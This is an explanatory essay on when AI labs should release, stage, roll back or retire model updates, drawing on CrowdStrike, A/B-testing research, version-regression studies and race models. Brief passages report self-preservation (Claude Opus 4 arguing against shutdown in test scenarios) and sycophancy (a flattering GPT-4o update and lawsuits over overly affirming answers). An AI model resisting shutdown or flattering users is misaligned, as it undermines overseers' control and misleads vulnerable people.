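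CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of four earlier updates for the same feature among the company's reasons for trusting the new one. Those successes were poor evidence, because none of the earlier updates had used the input that was missing. A lab can make the same mistake if it treats a run of successful updates as proof that the next one is safe, even though the next one changes something the others did not.

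CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not repair those that had crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. In the terms of the worked example, the residual loss was very high even though the rollback was fast.

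If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. A few hundred would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, since it appeared almost at once and was easy to detect. The company sent such updates quickly so that it could respond to new attacks, and delaying them can leave customers exposed. But this update was meant to collect data on *possible* new techniques, so waiting an hour would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike now sends these updates to successively larger groups, pausing between groups to study the results, and lets customers decide when to receive them.

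### Why winning changes disappoint

A staged release can also show whether an update helps at all, and many changes don't. In a 2022 paper, Ron Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer collected success rates from large A/B testing programmes. About a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved their target measure. The rate was about 15% at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and about 10% at Google Ads and Netflix, where engineers had already made many of the easy improvements.

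When few changes help, a fair number of the apparent successes are due to chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 help and the rest do nothing. With a typical test, 80 of the helpful changes pass, but about 22 of the useless ones also pass by chance. More than a fifth of the changes that pass therefore do nothing.

Even changes that do help tend to look better than they are, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose every change has a true gain of 1, the measurements have a standard error of 1, and the company ships only changes with a measured gain of at least 2. The shipped changes will average a measured gain of about 2.5, because only those with lucky measurements pass. Larger tests lower the standard error, which reduces the exaggeration.

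In the worked example, the benefit of 100 might come from such a test. If the true benefit is 40, shipping to everyone is worth 0.9 × 40 − 50 = −14, so the lab should not do it. A month-long release to 1% of users would still be worth about 32, if the delay again reduces the benefit by a tenth. The lab also gets a new measurement from people whose earlier results did not influence its choice, and can use it instead of the first when deciding whether to ship to everyone else.

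OpenAI faced a related problem when it chose the flattering GPT-4o update from a handful of candidates, partly because users preferred it. Picking the candidate with the highest score favours lucky measurements and any fault that raises the score. More data would have corrected for luck but not for people's liking for flattery.

### What carries over to AI models

A canary release should work well for AI faults that appear quickly and monitoring can detect, such as slow replies, broken tools or a sudden rise in refusals. These resemble the failures that software engineers already look for. The evidence from Facebook or CrowdStrike is much less useful for faults that appear slowly or that monitoring can't detect.

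The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was in effect a small release, but it did not expose the flattery. If a lab's measurements can't reveal a fault, s is zero, and the month-long release in the example is worth 31, less than the 40 from shipping to everyone. Before a small release starts, the lab needs to choose at least one measurement that the suspected fault would make worse. For flattery, experts could read a sample of conversations and judge whether the model agreed with users when it should have corrected them.

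Slow harms such as emotional dependence are harder to catch with a staged release. If each month of delay reduces the benefit by 10, a year-long trial would eliminate it. The lab could instead keep 1% of people on the current version for a year and give everyone else the update. This would give up about 1% of the benefit and allow a long comparison. But the lab would learn of the harm only after nearly everyone had been exposed to it, so the result would mainly help with later updates.

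Small changes can also build up over many releases. Savor and colleagues give the example of updates that each use 0.05% more of a computer's processing capacity. With 100 such updates a week, the increase comes to 260% in a year, though no single update looks unreasonable. A model could become more flattering in the same way, a little with each version. A lab that compares each candidate only with the current version may never notice the change, so it should also compare candidates with a version from several updates ago.

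The updates also differ in size. The median update at Facebook changed 33 lines, while an update to a model's weights may combine many adjustments and affect answers on every subject. Engineers can put a new prompt or tool behind a feature flag, but they can't switch off one learned behavior and keep the rest. In this respect, releasing a retrained model is more like OANDA's releases to the banks. Testing the parts separately may not help either, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. The case for frequent small releases is therefore much stronger for prompts and settings than for new models.

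Users who receive an update first can also affect people who don't have it. An A/B test normally assumes that one person's experience doesn't depend on which version other people have. If an update makes the model better at writing scams, the scammers who receive it may be satisfied, but most of their victims are among the other 99%. Comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm.

This kind of harm is also not proportional to the number of users. A criminal needs only one account with the new version, and can open many accounts to improve the chance of getting one. If a 1% release allows a share h of the full harm before staff stop it, the release is worth 81.1 − 50h. With h at 0.01, this is the original 80.6, but if the first group includes people who can do half the total harm, it falls to about 56. For dangerous abilities, the lab should therefore choose who gets the new version first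 instead of selecting users at random.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview in this way, through Project Glasswing. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, as *The Oracle's Gambit* recounts. The same ability could help attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model that could complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion.

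*The Oracle's Gambit* uses a game to explain why giving both sides the model at once may not help defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a fix. Each week, each side attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on its model. A step with a success chance of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps with the paper's estimates gives the following average times for a single flaw.

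| Who has which model | Attack ready | Fix shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When attackers and defenders both move to the newer model, both get faster, but the attackers' average lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. When only defenders have it, they usually finish first. They need the extra time because users take about nine weeks to install a fix, and attackers can find the flaw by studying the fix.

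In the game, the lab chooses how many weeks defenders have the new model before attackers get it, and each week of delay lowers the lab's payoff. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Keeping the model from everyone is worse, because defenders then have to work with the older one.

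The general advice to give some head start is more reliable than the 24-week figure. When the researchers varied their estimates at random, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases for each of four pairs of successive models. But the best length fell to about 12 weeks when there was only one flaw. The estimates came from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and converted benchmark results into weekly chances of success. The researchers didn't measure the weekly cost of delay either. They picked a value from the range in which a limited head start is the best policy, so the model can't show that Anthropic's actual costs lie in that range.

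The game also leaves out rival labs, which might release a similar model and end the head start early. The lab in the game sets the length of the head start at the beginning, so it can't respond to what it learns. A real lab could extend the head start if partners were still finding serious flaws faster than they could fix them, or end it once most fixes had reached users.

Selected partners can tell the lab a great deal about security, but much less about how the model will affect ordinary people. Professional engineers who search code for flaws are unlikely to discover that the model flatters lonely users or gives poor medical advice. A lab that wants to learn about both kinds of harm needs two groups of early users. It can let the partners use the model until they have fixed the most urgent flaws, and then give it to a small random sample of the public before releasing it to everyone.

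## The version already in use: what it costs and what it is worth

When a lab holds back an update, people stay on the current version, which may be doing harm that the update would stop or doing something well that the update would break. The worked example included neither possibility, and assumed that users lose only the improvement they go without.

### When waiting prolongs harm

While a lab delays an update, the known faults stay in the deployed system. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved its model's answers to people in acute distress. Another month of testing might have revealed a new fault, but those people would have gone without the better answers during that month.

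Suppose the current version in the worked example has a security hole that costs users k a month, on top of the other figures. The update closes the hole even if the update is faulty, and if the lab drops the update, staff can close the hole another way at the end of the month. Shipping now is still worth 40, but waiting is worth only 81 − k, so the lab should wait only if the hole costs less than 41 a month.

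Faster tests make waiting much easier to justify. If the same tests took a day instead of a month, waiting would be worthwhile unless the hole cost more than about 1,490 a month. The lab may also be able to ship the fix separately, perhaps as a change to the system prompt, and keep testing the rest of the update.

### A bad patch or an open hole

People who run computer networks have long faced this choice with security patches. A patch closes a hole that attackers may already know about, but it may also break the system. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, tried to work out how long an administrator should wait. In their model, the administrator should install a patch at the first time t when

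p_fail(t) × (cost of a bad patch) + (cost of installing) ≤ p_breach(t) × (cost of a breach)

The chance that the patch will turn out to be bad, p_fail, falls over time as other people install it and report problems. The chance of a breach, p_breach, rises as attackers learn about the security hole. If installation is free and a breach costs three times as much as a bad patch, an administrator who thinks the patch has a 9% chance of being bad should install it once the chance of a breach reaches 3%.

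To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Vendors had patched 112 of the flaws and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems with the patches came to light within about 18 days, but one took 500 days. New reports of problems slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues suggest installing patches at one of those two points.

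Those delays reflect only the risk of a bad patch, because Beattie and colleagues could not measure the risk of a breach. They cite an experiment in which attackers could break into an old, unpatched Linux machine within days of it being put online. Even ten days may be far too long to wait before patching a machine that exposed.

Another weakness of the rule is that it finds the time when the two expected losses are equal, which need not be when their total is lowest. An administrator should instead compare what each further delay saves with what it risks. In this sample, waiting 18 days would have avoided a 9% chance of installing a bad patch. If a bad patch takes 100 hours to repair, the wait saves nine hours on average. If a breach takes 200 hours to repair, the wait is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach during those 18 days is below 4.5%.

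Administrators who wait to install an update learn from the reports of those who install it first. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. A lab that withholds an update from everyone gets no such reports, so it has to learn from tests or a staged release. A business that stays on an older model while other customers try the new one is much better placed to learn by waiting.

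Careless updates can also make later fixes less effective. Beattie and colleagues point out that when vendors issue unreliable patches, administrators have good reason to delay the next one, and their systems stay open to attack in the meantime. Customers who have had trouble with a model update may likewise put off one that fixes a safety problem.

### Better on average, worse for some

An update can raise a model's average score and still break things that particular users rely on. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this in image recognition. They call it a *negative flip* when the old model gets an item right and the new one gets it wrong, and a *positive flip* when the reverse happens. The *negative flip rate* is the share of all test items that flip negatively, so

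change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

A two-point gain could mean that the update fixed 2% of items and broke none, or that it fixed 12% and broke 10%.

Users notice the difference because they learn what they can trust a system with. Gagan Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2019 about how these mental models affect the performance of people working with AI. *MUSCLE*, a 2024 Apple study by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, cites that work and argues that even replacing one wrong answer with another can be a nuisance, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

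The Apple team measured flips in several open-weight language models after training each version for the same task. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a test of everyday language understanding rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of the items flipped from right to wrong, and slightly more flipped from wrong to right.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues add a small set of weights and train them to follow the new model where the prediction is already correct and the old model where it is not. For the Llama update, this cut negative flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It did little when the new model was much better than the old one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) instead blends the weights of the old and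 new models. In text classification, this reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three without losing the new model's accuracy.

More recent updates still cause many flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) found that moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test by 2.1 points but made 29% of the previously correct answers wrong. Those answers were about 12% of all questions, which is the figure comparable to Apple's. On a school mathematics test, the same update made fewer than 3% of the previously correct answers wrong.

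Some of these flips are due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked pairs of models 2,000 questions, ten times each. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and wrongly flagged a change on 25% of those on which it had not.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each, to allow for chance. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. When they shuffled the models' labels at random, they found almost no changes.

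| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

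Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so the shares are probably lower in everyday use. The 3.9-point fall in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring allowed small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that needs an exact format could stop working.

Rolling back to the old version also causes negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Once users rely on the new version, a rollback can therefore disrupt more work than the update did.

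A lab could in principle run both the old and new versions and send each request to the one more likely to get it right. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of three trials produced a clear gain, 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming tasks. The method also requires access to the models' internal calculations, and the lab has to pay to run both models.

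### Who holds the option

A simpler remedy is to let users choose their version. Suppose a sound update in the worked example is worth 125 in total to nine-tenths of users but causes a total loss of 25 to the other tenth because it breaks things they rely on. The net value is still 100. If that tenth can stay on the current version, they avoid both that loss and any hidden fault in the update. Shipping now is then worth 0.9 × 125 − 0.1 × 450 = 67.5 instead of 40, so the lab should be willing to spend up to 27.5 on keeping the current version available. The option value of waiting for tests also falls, from 41 to about 34. This assumes that users know which version suits them.

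Businesses that use a model through an API can often delay an update by *pinning* a version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of the newest one. They can then test the successor before they switch. But the lab decides when to shut down the pinned version, and all requests to it fail after that date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models.

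Kim searched the public code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had been shut down. Some of the affected projects may not have been in active use, and only 40% of the late changes that Kim's coders checked fixed something that had broken. But some failures went unnoticed, including one in a program for identifying dog breeds, which answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

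Longer notice seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. For six Anthropic retirements with 60 to 114 days' notice, between 79% and 98% of the changes came late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only 14% came late, but that retirement required developers to rewrite their code, which may have led them to plan ahead. For an OpenAI model retired with six months' notice, 97% of the changes still came after the shutdown.

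Many customers also did little to learn about the replacement. Only 11% of the changes added a test or check, and most simply substituted the new model's name. A notice period has option value only if the customer uses it to test whether the new model works. Labs have little commercial reason to push customers to do this, because only 8% of the changes that named a replacement moved to another provider.

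### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

People who use a chatbot directly usually have less choice than API customers. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, ChatGPT users lost the older model at once. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. Some told the company they needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

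In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that it had used the feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The six-month reprieve therefore gave OpenAI time to improve the replacement and users time to adjust. For a service with 500 million users, though, 0.1% is still 500,000 people.

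Keeping GPT-4o may also have harmed some users. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The summary presents these concerns as a reason for the retirement, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention them. If the allegations are true, the model may have put some of its most attached users at the greatest risk, so their wish to keep it is weak evidence that keeping it was good for them.

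OpenAI has since begun to withdraw GPT-4o from the API too. It scheduled the original May 2024 version for shutdown on October 23, 2026, as 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported. The remaining versions are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Some users are still campaigning for the model, and one proposed in October that OpenAI publish its weights. Publishing them would let people keep GPT-4o indefinitely, but OpenAI could then never withdraw it, whatever the courts or later research found.

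Later retirements have caused complaints too. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of GPT-5.6 consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. OpenAI gives some institutions more control than it gives individuals. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities on the Enterprise and Edu plans can turn on selected older models for a limited period.

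### What preserving the weights preserves

Labs retire old models partly because running them is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than running it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists.

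Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lets it bring a model back later, but gives users no right to demand that it do so. Restoring exactly what users had would also require the old prompts, settings and serving software. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi notes that the promise ends if the company ceases to exist, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case.

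Anthropic's reasons go beyond users' preferences. Researchers may want to study old models, and the company considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. It also sees a safety risk in replacing them. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and, when it had no other options, engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". If a deployed model acted this way, replacing it could itself cause harm.

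In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic usually shuts older models down entirely, but it then made an exception for Opus 3, partly because the model was popular. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

### Skipping to the successor

If a better model is coming soon, a lab or its customers may do best to skip the current update. The update in the worked example loses 10 of its benefit with each month of delay, as it would if it brought users 10 a month for ten months. If a successor replaces it after only four months, its full benefit is 40, but a fault could still do 500 worth of harm. With a 10% chance of a fault, shipping now is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 500 = −14. Testing for a month and then shipping the update only if it is sound is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27.

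Switching also takes work. If users spend 15 units of effort adapting to each new version, shipping after a month of tests is worth only 13.5, and the lab should skip the update if the successor is less than two and a half months away. The work varies widely between customers. In Kim's data, the median change added six lines of code to software that only sends prompts to a model, but nearly 700 to software built on a fine-tuned model.

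Xu and Wu's results suggest that skipping a version can also reduce breakage. A customer who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen performance get reliably worse on 6% of the olympiad problems at the first step and 15% at the second. A customer who went straight to GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen it get reliably worse on only 5%, because some of the changes cancelled out. But that customer would have missed GPT-5.5, which had the highest average score of the three on those problems.

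The main risk of skipping a model is that its successor arrives late or has faults of its own. Another model is nearly always on the way, so someone who keeps waiting for the next one may never update. A business that skips a model also gives up any experience with it that would have made the next one more useful. In 1997, Steven Grenadier and Allen Weiss modelled investment in a series of innovations. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarises their work as showing how what a company learns from adopting one technology can affect its later choices.

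In Tewari's own model, a company deciding whether to build AI into its operations can deploy it now, run a small pilot, or wait until it has seen how much the technology improves. If it deploys now, it pays for the installation at once and captures only a share, ρ, of later improvements. The company earns nothing directly from a pilot but learns to use AI better. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm, and may have a commercial interest in how companies adopt AI.

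Suppose AI is worth 10 to the company in the first period and installation costs 15. A pilot costs 2 and makes AI 20% more valuable to the company later. ρ is 0.2. In the second period, AI will be worth either 10 or 30 with equal odds if progress is slow, and either 20 or 40 if it is fast.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 7 | 9 |
| Run a pilot | 8.5 | 19 |
| Wait | 7.5 | 15 |

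Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but a company that has already committed gains the least from it. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The paradox depends on ρ being low. If ρ were 0.5, deploying now would be worth 10 under slow progress and would be the best choice.

The model probably understates the value of early deployment, because it doesn't allow a company that deploys now to pay to reinstall the system later. If it did, deploying now would be worth 13.5 instead of 9 under fast progress, but still less than a pilot. Kim's figures suggest that most of the software he studied has a high ρ, since developers can often switch to a newer model by changing a few lines. The case for waiting is stronger for a company that has fine-tuned a model, because it has to repeat much of that work when the model changes.

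## Competition: how rivals reduce the value of waiting

While a lab waits, a rival may launch something similar and take some of its customers. In the worked example, a month's delay loses 10 of the 100 because users go without the improvement. Losing customers adds to that loss and gives the lab less reason to wait.

Suppose a month's wait removes L from the 100, counting both the delay itself and any loss to rivals. With perfect tests, waiting is worth 0.9 × (100 − L), which is more than the 40 from shipping now if L is below about 56. With tests that catch half of all faults and wrongly block 5% of sound updates, waiting is worth 0.855 × (100 − L) − 25, and the limit on L falls to 24. The delay removes 10 even without rivals, so the further loss to competition must stay below about 46 with perfect tests and 14 with the imperfect ones for waiting to remain the better choice.

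The limits are lower still if the lab can undo part of the harm with a rollback.

| Share of harm that remains after a rollback | Most the month can cost with perfect tests | Most it can cost with tests that catch half of faults |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 24 |
| Half | 28 | 9 |
| A fifth | 11 | Under 1 |

Waiting can therefore be worthwhile for a lab that is about to publish a model's weights and has a good test, even if the lab loses a lot to rivals in the meantime. It isn't worth such a loss for a lab with a mediocre test and an effective rollback, which often has little reason to wait even without competition.

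Usually the lab doesn't know whether a rival will launch that month. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival launches and takes half of the remaining benefit. The update is then worth 76.5 on average after the delay, so L is 23.5 and waiting for the weaker tests is only just worthwhile. If the chance is 40%, the lab should ship without waiting.

Competition can also make a faulty update more harmful, because customers who can easily switch to a better product can also leave after a bad release. If this raises the harm from 500 to 600, the limit with the weaker tests rises from 24 to 30.

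When a customer moves to a rival, the lab loses business, but others may not be worse off. Suppose a month's delay costs the lab 30, including 20 in business that goes to an equally good competitor. With the weaker tests, waiting is worth about 35 to the lab, which is less than shipping now, so it ships. Waiting is worth 52 when everyone's gains and losses are counted, which is more than shipping now, so the lab should have waited.

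### What a few weeks cost a lab

There is little public evidence on how much a lab loses by launching a few weeks late. Labs don't publish how many customers leave during a delay. Changes in market share after a launch are hard to interpret, because a new model often arrives with new prices and features, and rivals may launch at about the same time.

Existing business customers seem slow to switch providers. In Kim's study, few developers switched even when a model's retirement forced them to edit their software. Delaying an improvement by a month would probably drive away even fewer. But this finding doesn't cover new customers choosing their first provider, or people who can open a different chatbot in seconds.

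How long a lead lasts gives another rough estimate. By the AI Security Institute's measure, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Suppose the update's whole value of 100 depends on staying ahead, and rivals will catch up on a fixed date. A month's delay then loses 25 if the lead would have lasted four months and 14 if it would have lasted seven. The limit of 24 is between the two. The loss could be larger because rival labs with closed models may catch up sooner, or smaller because few updates get all their value from being ahead.

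Competitors can start to respond quickly. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Starting a project is much easier than releasing a product, but a quick response shortens the time a lab benefits from being first.

### Why each rival wants to go first

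*Preemption* means acting early because a rival who acts first would take much of the gain. It can make two companies move too soon even when both know that waiting would be better.

Suppose two labs are preparing similar products. Launching first would be worth 20 today, and each month of preparation adds 10 until month five, when the product is ready. Launching second is worth 50, regardless of when the first lab launches. A lab without a rival would wait until month five and gain 70.

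That plan fails when there is a rival. If one lab intends to launch in month five, the other can launch the day before and gain almost 70 instead of 50. The first lab can foresee this and plan to launch a day before that. The same reasoning applies to every date back to month three, when launching first and launching second are both worth 50. Before then, each lab would rather let the other go first. One lab therefore launches in month three, both gain 50, and neither gets the extra 20 from waiting until month five.

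Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalizes the two companies' gains in this way. The result doesn't extend to every market with more than two companies. They also found an exception that matters for labs. If going first brings only a small advantage, both companies may adopt the technology late, at the date best for them jointly.

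### When rivals hold back together

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) combines preemption with the option to wait. Two companies can each pay to start research towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Once a company starts, its discovery may come at any time, so the company that starts second can still win the patent.

In one outcome, one company starts early to get ahead and the other follows later. If research succeeds almost immediately, starting first is decisive and the option to wait loses its value. With Pindyck's earlier figures, a company without a rival would wait until the patent was worth twice the cost of the research, while a company in this extreme race would start as soon as the patent was worth the cost.

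In the other outcome, both companies hold back for longer than a single company would. Each knows that if it starts, the other will follow at once, setting off an expensive race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone tries to break away near the finish. This outcome is more likely when the patent's value is very uncertain or when discoveries take a long time, because both reduce the advantage of starting first relative to the value of waiting.

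Even when two companies could both hold back, they may still race to start early. A company may start early only because it fears the other is about to, although both would gain more by waiting. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" but thinks companies are more likely to wait, since that is better for both. That may be optimistic for AI labs, which can't see each other's launch plans.

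The model also shows that a delay can be too long. Companies that hold back for fear of a race start later than they would if they could plan their research together. A lab could likewise withhold a useful update because releasing it would prompt rivals to release theirs, even though the lab has nothing left to test.

### Tan's argument that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals won't necessarily slow down, however large the possible harm, if that harm would fall on everyone. He studies the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can.

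Tan's first premise is that there are two players, such as the United States and China, and that whoever deploys AGI first takes nearly all of the prize. His second is that unsafe AGI would cause a catastrophe that harmed both players equally. The third is that a player who holds back doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely, because the other will deploy instead. The payoffs are then

first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

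second = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, S is the second player's share of it, and I is the cost of deploying. The chance that AGI is safe is π, and D is the harm that each player suffers if it isn't.

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs. A player compares going first with going second, so the harm cancels out. Going first is better whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D is absent from this condition, so a larger catastrophe doesn't change when a player deploys. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

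Suppose the prize is 100, deploying costs 10, the chance of safety is 80%, an unsafe system does 500 of harm to each player, and the second player wins nothing. Going first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and going second is worth −100, which is the expected harm. Each player would rather go first, although both expect to lose. If the harm doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −130 and −200, but going first is still better by 70.

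With a harm of 500, a player prefers going first to going second once the prize exceeds 12.5, but expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the harm is 1,000, the upper end rises to 262.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5, so greater danger widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In his AGI race, a state that holds back doesn't get that protection.

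The race gets worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player believes that its own AGI has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 25 if the harm is 500 and 50 if it is 1,000. The players most worried about catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

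Tan's remedies make the payoffs less alike. A regulator could require whoever deploys to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To match the interests of both players, the penalty would have to be twice D, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the players could agree to share the prize. In the example, the first player would wait as long as their joint interest requires only if the second received about 48% of the prize.

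### Whether one player's restraint changes the risk

Most of Tan's argument is simple algebra, so its strength depends on the third premise. He assumes elsewhere that more time for safety research makes AGI safer, so if one player's restraint gives both players more time, it reduces the risk. The harm cancels out only because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys now.

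In the example, suppose both players wait a month, the chance of safety rises from 80% to 85%, and each then has an even chance of going first. If the harm is 500, waiting together is worth −37.5 to each player and going first today is worth −30, so each would still rather deploy. If the harm is 1,000, waiting together is worth −112.5 and going first today is worth −130, so each would rather wait, provided the other does too. The decision now depends on the size of the harm, and it switches from deploying to waiting when the harm passes 650.

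Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gains A and the second gains B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

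If the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating improves a country's prospects by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the gain is 20. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept to the normal pace. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If c is 30, neither country wants to accelerate alone, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. This is a *coordination game*, in which the countries need assurance that the other will keep to the normal pace more than they need different incentives.

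In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that cooperation between states is strategically sound.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes players already racing, who assume their rival will go ahead. But his argument depends largely on that assumption. In the RAND model too, a country that expects its rival to accelerate ignores the shared cost, because the rival's acceleration alone is enough to cause it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the risk might be greater if both accelerated. If so, one country's restraint would reduce the danger even if the other accelerated.

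### Visible stops and hidden models

Two 2026 papers examine what happens when rivals can see and respond to each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance raises a company's profits but may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Stopping ends the risk, and the companies keep earning from what they have already built.

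If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither will race past the point where a company continuing alone would lose more from the danger than it would gain from a bigger lead. At that point, either company can stop first without being left behind, because the other would stop too.

Competition still pushes the companies further than they would otherwise go. In one of the paper's examples, they stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if they always split the prize evenly, but may go as far as 3.5 if the more advanced company gets a larger share. Doubling the initial risk lowers that limit to 1.7, so in this model a greater shared danger does deter the companies from going as far.

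The result depends on fast and reliable information. If a company takes a long time to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival falls behind while the risk keeps rising. Both may then race until a disaster happens. A company also has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may never stop.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and a disaster is possible only when the most advanced company is ahead of safety research. A company's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing.

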